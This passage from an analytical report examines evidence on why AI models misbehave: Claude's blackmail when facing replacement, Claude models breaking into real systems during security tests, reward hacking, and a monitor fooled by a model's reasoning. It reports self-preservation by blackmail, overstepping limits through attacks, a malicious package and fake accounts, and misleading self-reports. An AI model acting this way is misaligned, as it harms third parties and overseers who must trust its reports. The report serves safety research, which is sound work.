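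They also checked the method against actual retraining. They trained models about the size of GPT-2 (2019) with and without the sentences that carried some property, such as a point of grammar or a fact, and looked at whether influence functions picked out those sentences. On average, the top-ranked examples were relevant, but they did not always have the property, and the results varied with the property, the model size and the approximation. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite an earlier study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact reached the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes other studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the effects of changing the data.

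Repetition in training data makes it harder to trace a model's behavior, such as mentioning goblins, to specific documents. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model invented facts, so they knew which documents were responsible. They measured recall, the share of those documents that a method ranked at the top. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK, and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC, a form of influence function. An ordinary keyword search did well throughout. Yu and colleagues then changed how the methods measure error and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document, which raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points.

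OpenAI could already find training examples containing "goblin" with a keyword search. Training-data attribution would add something only if it found influential examples without the word, and its results are least certain for those examples. Attribution also works on training examples, while the Nerdy reward is a rule for scoring answers, so OpenAI would need the answers the model gave during reinforcement learning, along with their scores, to trace the habit back to the reward.

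### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Even a complete search of the training data can miss a cause. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and disputes this effect. The researchers give a "teacher" model a system prompt saying that it loves cats, then have it continue sequences of random numbers. They discard any output containing anything but numbers and separators. They fine-tune a "student" model on the rest, without the cat prompt, and ask for its favorite animal. The student names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning, although the fine-tuning data contained no mention of cats.

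Nief and colleagues reproduced the effect but found that it depended on the training method and the system prompt. It appeared when they used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the model, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. In one experiment, a student model trained and tested under the same prompt mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers, compared with 0.9% under a different prompt. They could not check whether LoRA also explained the original results on OpenAI's models, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

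Other researchers have found the effect in more kinds of data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports it in eight new tasks, again with LoRA. *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (2026) describes passing on a preference for dolphins through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. The preference rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text had nothing to do with dolphins and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) reports that data attribution is not a dependable safeguard either.

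There is no sign that OpenAI's goblins spread this way, and its search found many examples that contained the words themselves. But the company's remedy included a filter for creature words, which would not catch a preference carried by other text. OpenAI could check for this by taking answers from a goblin-prone model, discarding every one that mentions a creature, and fine-tuning a model without the habit on the rest. It would fine-tune a second copy of that model on answers to the same questions from a model without the habit. If the first copy consistently mentioned goblins more than the second over several runs, the word filter had missed text that carried the preference.

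## Anthropic's explanation of blackmail by text in the training data

In May 2026, Anthropic attributed Claude's blackmail to internet text about evil AI in the pretraining data. Anthropic had seen this behavior only in fictional test scenarios. Unlike OpenAI, which could search its training data for the word "goblin", it had no such word to look for.

### The blackmail tests

Anthropic first reported the blackmail in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, a document on the model's pre-release testing. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* gives a fuller account. The model plays Alex, an agent that reads a company's email and has instructions to serve American interests. From the emails, it learns that the company is turning toward a "global perspective" and that an executive, Kyle Johnson, will replace it that afternoon with a model that shares the new goal. It also learns that Johnson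 is having an affair. In 96 of 100 runs, Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair.

Anthropic tested what triggered the blackmail by changing the scenario. When the replacement model had the same goals as Alex, Opus 4 still blackmailed Johnson in 86% of runs. When Anthropic removed both the conflict over goals and the threat of replacement, none of the 16 models it tested blackmailed anyone. These results are good evidence about the trigger, but they don't show why a model would respond to it with blackmail.

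The 96% figure also comes from a scenario that Anthropic tuned to produce misbehavior. Its researchers repeatedly revised the prompts and closed off other options, for instance by implying that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind. They acknowledged a possible "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which a model uses the affair because the emails mention it so prominently.

### What outsiders found

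Anthropic released its code, so this is one of the most reproducible test cases in these reports. Inspect Evals' *Agentic Misalignment* adapts the code for the UK government's testing software and includes results from reruns.

| Test | Anthropic, 100 runs | Inspect Evals, 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, blackmail | 96% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4, blackmail without a goal conflict | 86% | 80% |
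| GPT-4.1, blackmail | 80% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, blackmail | 65% | 30% |
| GPT-4o, blackmail | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4, leaking secrets to a rival company | 57% | 100% |

The reruns confirm that Opus 4 usually chose blackmail. With only ten runs, most of the gaps could be due to chance, but the last one probably isn't. If the true rate were 57%, ten leaks in ten runs would happen only about 0.4% of the time. Part of the difference may come from the graders, since Inspect Evals uses Claude Sonnet 4 by default to judge the answers, while Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and some text matching.

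Newer models behave differently. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports no harmful actions in 48 runs of a blackmail scenario and an espionage scenario on four models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model had only six blackmail runs, so the result rules out only blackmail rates above 39% for any one model. About half of the blackmail runs also hit a length limit before the model finished its answer, although its reasoning up to that point rejected blackmail. The paper suggests that developers may now train their models to refuse these well-known scenarios, and Anthropic has confirmed that it trained Haiku 4.5 on similar ones. An outsider who wants to reproduce the original behavior therefore needs an older model that a company still serves.

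### Three versions of the claim

Anthropic wrote on X that it believed the original source of the blackmail was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (Euronews, 2026). Its researchers Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) were more cautious, writing in the technical post *Teaching Claude Why* that the model "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction. In a shorter post for the public, *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic traced the behavior to the pretrained model and did not mention evil AI. Ars Technica put the claim about fiction in its headline, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026).

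The statement on X claims that the blackmail came from pretraining and not from later training, that text about AI was the part of the pretraining data that mattered, and that portrayals of AI as evil mattered in particular. Anthropic's experiments mostly address the first claim.

### The evidence about the origin

Kutasov and colleagues considered whether later training had caused the behavior, either because safety training accidentally rewarded it or because training meant to improve the model's abilities had a bad side effect. They now think the main cause was that nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, without the tools an agent uses. When the model acted as an agent, it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as its pretraining led it to expect an AI to behave.

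To check whether its post-training was rewarding misaligned behavior, Anthropic ran a scaled-down version on a smaller model. The rate of misaligned behavior fell slightly and then leveled off. If the safety training had been rewarding such behavior, the rate should have risen. But the run focused on safety data, so it is a poor test of whether other parts of post-training encouraged the behavior. For example, reinforcement learning on long coding tasks might teach a model to get around obstacles to its goal, and this experiment would not have detected that.

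In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 had a chance to sabotage cancer research. It sabotaged the research much less often when the scenario called the AI "Claude" than when the AI had a randomly chosen name, though the rate under "Claude" was still quite high. This suggests that safety training had tied good behavior to the Claude character and that a different name weakened the effect. The experiment doesn't show where the model learned its behavior under the other names, and there are several possible sources, such as science fiction or crime novels about human blackmailers.

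In the most relevant experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs, then on generic chats, and compared it with a model trained only on the chats. The stories reduced misbehavior in the tests, although no story was specifically about blackmail. This makes Anthropic's explanation more plausible, because it shows that text about fictional AIs can change how a model acts, even after some further training. But stories about well-behaved AIs could reduce misbehavior even if stories about evil AIs had never increased it. Kutasov and colleagues do not report an experiment that added or removed stories about evil AIs.

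Anthropic has previously made a much better supported claim about pretraining data. The system card for Opus 4 reports that an early checkpoint sometimes mentioned "Jones Foods", a chicken company that Anthropic's researchers had invented for an experiment on deceptive AI. About 150,000 transcripts from that experiment had ended up in the pretraining data. The checkpoint also repeated the experiment's made-up instructions, and it could hardly have learned such details from anything but text about the experiment. It did this most often when a prompt used the experiment's unusual formatting or asked similar questions about animal welfare. Blackmail cannot be traced to a particular source in the same way, because it is common in novels, news and court reports.

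### Why a working fix does not identify the cause

Anthropic has much stronger evidence that it can remove the behavior. The first three rows of this table give Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehavior across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime). The last row gives a blackmail rate from a separate experiment.

| Added training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
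| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 22% | 15% |
| Similar examples that also discuss the AI's values | 22% | 3% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 22% | About 1% |
| Documents on Claude's principles, with stories of good AIs | 65% | 19% |

The most informative result comes from the advice data, in which the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. At just 3 million tokens, this data worked at least as well as far larger sets of examples that closely resembled the tests. If a successful fix revealed the cause, this result would suggest that Claude blackmailed people because it had given too little ethical advice, while the result in the last row would suggest that science fiction was the cause.

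Enough training in good behavior could overwhelm a tendency to blackmail whether it came from science fiction, stories about people, or reinforcement learning, just as the filter removes false references regardless of what produced them.

*Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, a critique of the claim, similarly objects that the research Anthropic cited is only vaguely related to hyperstition, here meaning the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps to bring it about. That is somewhat too harsh, since the experiments with names and stories do bear on the origin of the blackmail, but they don't support a statement as specific as the one on X.

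The fix also has limits. Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test, but it trained both Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike those it was trained on. In a 2026 follow-up using other simulated workplaces, Anthropic described agents that altered records, hid a code change, mislabeled a transcript or coached a human proxy.

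### Pretraining models on different text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the kind of experiment needed to test Anthropic's claim, but on much smaller models. They pretrained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. The first version was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, they removed most text about AI, about 9% of the documents, and replaced it with more of the remaining text. For the other two, they added about 1% of synthetic documents to the ordinary text, showing AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one version and well for the other.

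Each model then answered thousands of questions that described a situation and offered an aligned and a misaligned action. One set of questions came from articles, and the synthetic documents covered similar situations. A second set came from textbooks and tested whether any effect carried over to situations the documents had not covered. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

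| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behavior added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behavior added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI from the training data lowered the misaligned share by 14 and 18 percentage points. This is the best available evidence that ordinary writing about AI can make a model behave worse. However, the filter removed general discussion of AI as well as stories about evil machines, so the result doesn't show that the stories caused the misalignment.

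Adding bad examples tests that more directly, and the effect was small. The misaligned share rose from 45% to 51% on the article questions and did not rise on the textbook questions. A model that picked answers at random would score 50%, so part of the rise could come from the model answering more randomly.

Tice and colleagues next gave all four models the same post-training, using example answers and preference data. The model with added good examples still did best. With a system prompt asking it to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model with added bad examples now did better than the ordinary one, perhaps because bad behavior is easier to train out of a model that has been trained on many examples of it. Timing also seems to matter, because some versions given the bad examples only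 near the end of pretraining stayed worse after post-training.

These results support the general claim that pretraining text about AI can affect how a model behaves later. They give less support to the claim that portrayals of AI as evil made a finished model worse, because the effect in the main experiment reversed after post-training.

### How far the small models carry over

Tice and colleagues' models perform about as well as Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, and cannot work as agents. The models chose between two written options, whereas Opus 4 read emails and composed a threat. Their post-training also did not include the reinforcement learning that leading companies now use, which is the stage most likely to weaken an effect of pretraining or to create the behavior another way. Tice and colleagues cite evidence that larger models retain pretraining tendencies more strongly, but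 nobody knows how the effects of text about AI change with model size.

Tice and colleagues also trained only one model of each kind. Their margins of error cover differences in question wording but not random variation between training runs. The 36-point drop from adding good examples is probably too large to be due to chance, but the six-point rise from adding bad ones might be. Each run takes about 20,000 H100-hours, so a cluster of 256 H100s could train an extra model in a little over three days. They released their models, data and questions, so others can repeat or extend the work.

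### What would test the claim about Claude

An outsider could easily test this explanation with the released code by making Alex a human assistant who is about to lose his job and leaving the rest of the scenario unchanged. If Opus 4 threatened Johnson about as often in that role, stories about AI would seem unnecessary to explain the blackmail. If it threatened him much less often, that would support Anthropic's explanation, though the model might also have learned during post-training to treat AI characters differently.

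Anthropic could also test the role of later training without pretraining a new model. It could take the checkpoint from the end of Opus 4's pretraining, repeat the post-training with and without the reinforcement learning on coding and similar tasks, and run the blackmail test on both resulting models.

Testing whether text that portrays AI as evil caused the blackmail would require pretraining a large model several times. One version would leave out that text, another would leave out the same amount of neutral text about AI, and a third would leave out the same amount of fiction about human blackmailers. Anthropic would then give each version the same post-training as Opus 4. If the blackmail rate fell only in the first version, Anthropic would have strong evidence for its claim. A filter could still miss part of the cause, though. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports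 a fine-tuning experiment in which removing every harmful action from the training examples did not stop them from teaching the misbehavior. Only a handful of companies could afford to train these models, although anyone with an API account could run the blackmail test on them.

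## Anthropic's revised account of what its models believed during security tests

Claude's blackmail took place only in fictional scenarios, but in July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during security tests. It attributed the break-ins to what the models had believed. Six weeks later, after experimenting on the same models, Anthropic changed its explanation.

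### The July explanation

Anthropic uses capture-the-flag exercises to measure how well its models can break into computers. The model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", from a target machine. An outside company, Irregular, built the exercises in question. Claude was told in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left that access open.

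In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and copied user data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down, searched the internet for the target, and broke into an unrelated company's system. It stopped after recognizing that the company was real.

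In Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), dated July 30, the company wrote that Claude had taken these systems for parts of the exercise. It called that belief "arguably" reasonable, and the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a test.)

This implies a causal claim, that the models would have left the systems alone if they had known the systems were real. Some of the evidence in the July report already counted against it. Opus 4.7 recognized in all four runs that the company's system was real, and carried on. Mythos 5 wrote early in its run that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks showed 2026. Anthropic was relying on what the models had written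 and had not yet reported any experiment that changed the information the models saw.

On August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named two failures in the models. One was "motivated reasoning", meaning they may have interpreted evidence so as to keep believing they were in a simulation. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. It was still an open question whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that they were not in a simulation. On September 9, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) renamed the first failure "biased reasoning" and conceded that the company should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

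### Four ways of finding out why a model acted

The September report uses four methods. Researchers first read the chain of thought that came before each action. This is the easiest record to interpret, but models don't always write down what drives their actions. The researchers also stopped a transcript partway, asked the model a question, such as whether its targets were real, and collected its answers. Small changes in wording can change those answers, and a model may defend what it has already done.

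The third method was resampling from edited transcripts. The edits may look artificial, and another Claude model has to invent the replies of outside systems. The earlier steps also stay in the transcript, so the model may simply continue their pattern.

Finally, they used two tools to examine activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. One tool writes a paragraph describing an activation, but the paragraph can include invented details. The other produces only a score for each word, which measures how closely the activation resembles the average activation before that word.

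Anthropic trusts the chain of thought and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience with them. This ranking is odd, because a model's account of itself had just misled the company. Resampling doesn't depend on such accounts, and it tests a suspected cause by changing it.

### What Mythos 5 wrote and what it did

To test whether Mythos 5 could recognize signs of the real internet, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model one result at a time from the original run, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly treated results as evidence of a real system in only three cases, or about 1%. It described the results as part of a simulation in 72% of cases and did not address the question in 27%. Three cases are 1% of roughly 300, so these percentages seem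 to cover only part of the run, which had 1,881 actions.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the model, because the copies had not seen the prompt's assurance that there was no internet access. That assurance was a good reason to expect a simulation. Suppose it makes a simulation 1,000 times as likely as the real internet, and each result is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Ten independent results then make the two about equally likely, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and twenty make the real internet about 1,000 times as likely. Results from a very thorough replica would not be independent, but the model never tested systematically whether it was in one. The assurance can excuse the model's first mistakes but hardly a whole run of them. Showing the copies the prompt along with each result would separate the effect of the assurance from that of the model's own earlier steps.

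Resampling tests the July explanation more directly. If Mythos 5 attacked because it believed the internet was simulated, evidence that it was real should have stopped it. Anthropic restarted the run at action 67, just before the model committed to publishing the package, and added signs of a real system, such as certificate details. The model then wrote that its target might be real in more of the reruns, up from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. When Anthropic restarted the run at action 58, before the model had done any harm, it acted outside the exercise in 74% to 89% of reruns, whatever evidence Anthropic added.

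The effect was much larger when Anthropic inserted an unambiguous line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. The model never continued on its original route, and in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

Missing the signs that the systems were real doesn't fully explain why the model attacked, but the experiments also don't show that it knew the truth and lied. A model that treats any remaining doubt as permission to continue would behave the same way. In one rerun, Mythos 5 wrote that it was looking at the real index "or a very complete simulation" and went ahead. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* goes further than the evidence when it describes the model as "having convinced itself the consequences are not real".

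The position of the notice may also have mattered. In another experiment, Anthropic inserted a user message reminding the model which systems were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came in between. The notice about the live host also came immediately before the next step. Moving it back three turns would show how much of its effect was due to its content rather than its position.

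### The other two models

In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own. When researchers restarted it from the point where it had recognized the real company, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. If its chance of stopping were independent in each stretch of ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time, but if the same reasoning led it to the same decision each time, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. In either case, the original run was poor evidence that newer models behave better.

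In this model, the reasoning text could control the behavior. The model stopped in every rerun when Anthropic began the model's reasoning with a statement that the environment was real, and in none when the statement called the environment simulated. Anthropic reports no such test for Mythos 5, though one would be useful. If Mythos 5 continued even after its own reasoning began by calling the target real, its biased reasoning would look like an excuse for the attack rather than a cause of it.

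Opus 4.7 had made a different mistake. It evidently knew that the company was real but assumed it had permission. It acted against the company in about 69% of unedited reruns, and in 67% when Anthropic added a registration record showing that the company had existed for years. A banner stating that access was not permitted lowered the rate to 23%, and what the model still did was mostly harmless reading. A firmer note from the user lowered the rate to zero. When asked, the model claimed to have authorization in 75% of answers, but when Anthropic then asked who had granted it, the model always conceded that it had none.

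### How reliable are a model's reports about itself?

Mythos 5's answers about its own situation changed in ways that the evidence doesn't explain. Around the time it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged in up to 88% of answers that its actions might affect real systems. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and to near zero by the time the package was published. It then rose to about 40% after a compaction, which replaces the older part of a long transcript with a summary. A summary adds no new evidence about the internet, so the model's own accumulated text had probably been shaping its answers.

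The stated audience also affected the model's answers. When Anthropic described a question as a private note that operators would not read, the share of answers admitting possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. When researchers asked the model why it was continuing despite a risk it had just admitted, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that the target was real at 5%, then lowered this to 1% or 2% when challenged.

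In the resampling experiment, Anthropic asked almost the same question at almost the same stage of the run, and only 10% of answers acknowledged a possible effect on real systems. Differences in wording or grading may explain the gap between 88% and 10%, but a measure that varies this much can't establish what a model believes.

The models' activations provide little further evidence of what they believed. Anthropic found signs of uncertainty at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, versus 8.2% in comparable text. For 44 of the 234 actions whose reasoning mentioned a simulation, a description of the activations suggested that the environment was real. Anthropic gave no comparison rate for the second result and considers both inconclusive.

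Other research has found similar gaps between what models write and what causes their behavior. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a 2026 essay, cites work by Macar and colleagues on models that blackmail people when threatened with deletion. Sentences about self-preservation in the models' reasoning had a negligible effect on how often they resorted to blackmail. In its August post, Anthropic disclosed that it had accidentally trained on the chain of thought in some training runs, which may teach a model to hide its reasoning. If Mythos 5 went through such a run, its written reasoning is weaker evidence of what it believed.

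Reasoning text can also mislead automated monitors. One of Anthropic's monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about half when it could not. The monitor had treated the model's statements that everything was simulated as true, much as Anthropic had in July.

Anthropic had also claimed in July that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the attacks. Its tests found that the cybersecurity filters would have ended all three runs. But the instructions to carry out an attack would have triggered the filters within the first 7,000 tokens, before the models had a chance to leave the exercise. The safeguard for Claude Code's automatic mode would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's.

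### Mistake or misalignment

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls this kind of investigation model forensics. It defines a bad action as misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent, and as a mistake if the system didn't realize it was causing harm. The difference affects the remedy, because a simple block on dangerous commands may be enough for a confused model, but a model that is trying to do harm will look for a way around the block.

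The essay lists ten cases in which alarming behavior turned out to have a more innocent explanation. In one, Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18% when researchers deleted a line prompting the model to consider how its situation affected its ability to pursue its goals. The essay also warns that one behavior can fit many motives, and that a model may not have a single coherent belief.

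Its proposed remedy is to derive predictions from each possible motive and test them. Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, sometimes bypassed a check on its code instead of fixing the errors the check had found. If the model was avoiding work, it should do this less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and it did. If it knew that its developer would object, it might steer reviewers away from the evidence when given the chance, but it never did. The researchers concluded that the model was lazy and found no substantial evidence of misalignment, but cautioned that the second prediction could have failed for other reasons.

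Mythos 5 fits neither definition well. Anthropic found no attempt by the model to hide its actions, which counts slightly against its having known it was doing wrong, but a model that keeps writing that everything is simulated has no reason to hide anything. It is probably most useful to describe Mythos 5 by its behavior, which is to keep going unless it gets a clear, recent signal to stop. Unlike "it believed it was in a simulation", this description yields predictions about new situations.

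### Were newer models better?

The label "recklessness" mostly restates what the models did. To find out whether it was a broader tendency, Anthropic built simulated exercises, including some outside cybersecurity. The table gives results for five models. The first column counts runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or deceiving a person, in capture-the-flag exercises that the model could solve only by leaving the stated scope. The second counts attempts to escape a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, during ordinary technical work. The last scores biased reasoning in a separate test, from 1 (best) to 10.

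| Model | Harmful action | Sandbox escape attempt | Median bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 5 |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 4 |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 1 |

Anthropic presents the first column as an improvement in its newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But Opus 4.7, which is older than Mythos 5, did better than both. The main question is why Mythos 5 did so much worse than the models before and after it. Anthropic also wrote that Mythos 5 was the model most likely to attempt a sandbox escape, but in its own chart, Claude Sonnet 4.6 is higher, at 70%.

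Mythos 5 had a slightly better bias score than Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, yet it took harmful actions two to four times as often. This suggests that biased reasoning was at most part of the cause of the difference, though the evidence is not conclusive because the tests used different scenarios.

These results also weaken the July claim that Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. The simulated exercises had a stated scope, and Mythos 5 still did severe harm in 82% of runs.

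The rates are hard to apply to real use because the automated auditor running the simulation was trying to provoke bad behavior. A more fundamental problem is that in every run with a severely harmful action, the model correctly wrote that something about the situation was fake.

### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic searched its training records and found no single root cause of the biased reasoning. It hypothesizes that the later improvement came from changing its reinforcement learning and adding more "alignment environments", which are training tasks that teach a model to respect limits. In one kind, a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible, and the model earns a reward only by accepting failure.

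The best evidence is an experiment that started from a checkpoint midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning. The checkpoint had an average bias score of about 5.2. Further training with a broad set of alignment environments lowered the score to 2.8, while the released Mythos 5, which came from the same checkpoint, scored 4.1. Because the experiment changed the training itself, it shows that such environments can reduce the bias. But Anthropic reports only one training run of each kind, and it measured the bias score, not harmful actions.

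Anthropic also disclosed that it had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early alignment environments and one without. It left them out of the second version because it doubted their quality and had weak evidence that they made the model lazy. Employees found the second version more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now calls removing the environments a mistake that likely contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

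The second version was also trained with a reward that penalized unnecessary clarifying questions, which may have made it less likely to check whether a target was in scope. If Anthropic still has the first version, running it through the simulated exercises would show whether the two changes together made the model more dangerous. Measuring the effect of each change separately would require a third version with only one of them.

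The records of earlier training are harder to interpret. Some flawed tasks had no available solution, and Mythos 5 would sometimes guess passwords or invent data, reasoning correctly that the website was only a mock-up. In the affected families of tasks, this happened in about 0.65% of attempts early in training and 0.14% late in training. A model could learn from such tasks to treat anything odd as a simulation and to assume that anything is acceptable in one. But Mythos 5's rate fell during training, and Opus 5's rate late in training was higher, at 0.21%. Milder forms of biased reasoning stayed at about 2.5% to 2.7% throughout Opus 5's training, even as its score on the bias test improved sharply.

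In August, Anthropic had proposed another cause, reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards by cheating on its training tasks. The company trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In a simplified simulation of OpenAI models' July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, that model carried out the attack in 38% of runs. This shows that reward hacking can lead to such behavior. But Mythos 5 never carried out the attack in the same simulation, so the experiment does little to explain why Mythos 5 attacked real systems.

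### What outsiders can test

Anthropic released the transcript of the Mythos 5 run, so anyone can count how often the model's reasoning treated its surroundings as real and check whether Anthropic's quotations are fair. A tester could give the results to security experts or to other companies' models, with and without the original prompt, and ask whether the results came from a real system. Their answers would test Anthropic's statement that the evidence was clear, without relying on Claude's judgment or Anthropic's graders.

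Repeating the resampling requires Mythos 5, which Anthropic provides to certain partners without its usual cybersecurity filters. On Claude Fable 5, the filters would end the test almost immediately. People outside Anthropic would need the model's weights to repeat the analysis of activations, and the other two models' transcripts to check the findings on those models.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has run similar experiments on a separate incident. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs of AISI's tests, which deliberately allowed internet access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software maintainer and created fake accounts to press for its approval.

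In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted that run with up to 16 additions to the model's summary of its earlier work, each indicating that the maintainer was a real person or that the internet was real. After about four additions, Mythos 5, when asked, usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every rerun. When the summary also had a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 reruns, which is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 31%.

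This supports Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5's statements and actions don't match. The two groups shared findings during their work, so the result is not completely independent, but it comes from a different team and a different incident. Järviniemi and colleagues also found this mismatch in five of the six other models they tested, including two from OpenAI. Its size depended on the question, and only three Claude models showed a clear mismatch when simply asked whether the maintainer was real.

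Only Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it wrote more often that it might be in a test of its alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether better training or awareness of testing explains the newer models' behavior. This is hard to settle with simulations, since a model that behaves well because it has recognized a test looks the same as one that would behave well anyway.

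### The incident the first search missed

In July, Anthropic counted three incidents in a review of 141,006 test runs. The count was too low because Claude, which did the searching, had missed a group of transcripts in which models also had internet access. Anthropic found these transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, an outside evaluator. They included a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system after repeatedly trying to abandon a task that had become impossible.

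Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. Anthropic reports that this search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding all four known incidents is weak evidence that the search misses few others. A search that caught only half of incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and the known incidents may be easier to find than unknown ones. Anthropic could measure the miss rate by adding a few hundred transcripts altered to include realistic incidents and counting how many the search finds. Outsiders cannot check the result without access to the transcripts.

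### Records on the other side

When a model acts on someone else's computer, the computer's owner may have a record of it. In September, Anthropic first wrote that PyPI had removed the malicious package after about 90 minutes, then corrected this the next day to less than an hour. PyPI could determine the actual time from its logs.

A case from October shows how much such records can establish. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described models that submitted sensitive forms on live websites, exploited a software flaw, and got around restrictions on data or web access. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in one of these forms on a Philadelphia police site on July 18, suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder.

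The police did not know about this until Anthropic told them in October. They then found the submission among the site's tips, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. This confirmation is stronger than most incident reports get, because the record came from an organization with no reason to protect Anthropic.

Anthropic attributed most of the October cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it should stop. But Haiku 4.5 had been assigned to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. It may have ignored a restriction, mistaken the page for a mock-up, or just followed the assignment. A tip in a police database would look the same in each case, so it can confirm that the event happened but not what caused it.

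To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would need the assignment's exact wording and the transcript, both of which Anthropic holds, and would have to rerun the task with an explicit instruction not to submit forms. Anthropic withheld the names of the organizations in its October report, partly at their request, so outsiders can't ask the unnamed ones what their own records show.

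## Outside investigators at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Companies hold most of the evidence about why their models misbehave, so one way to check their explanations is to let outsiders examine that evidence. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, proposed a procedure for this on July 28, 2026. OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Within two months, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let METR investigate their incidents.

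### What METR proposed

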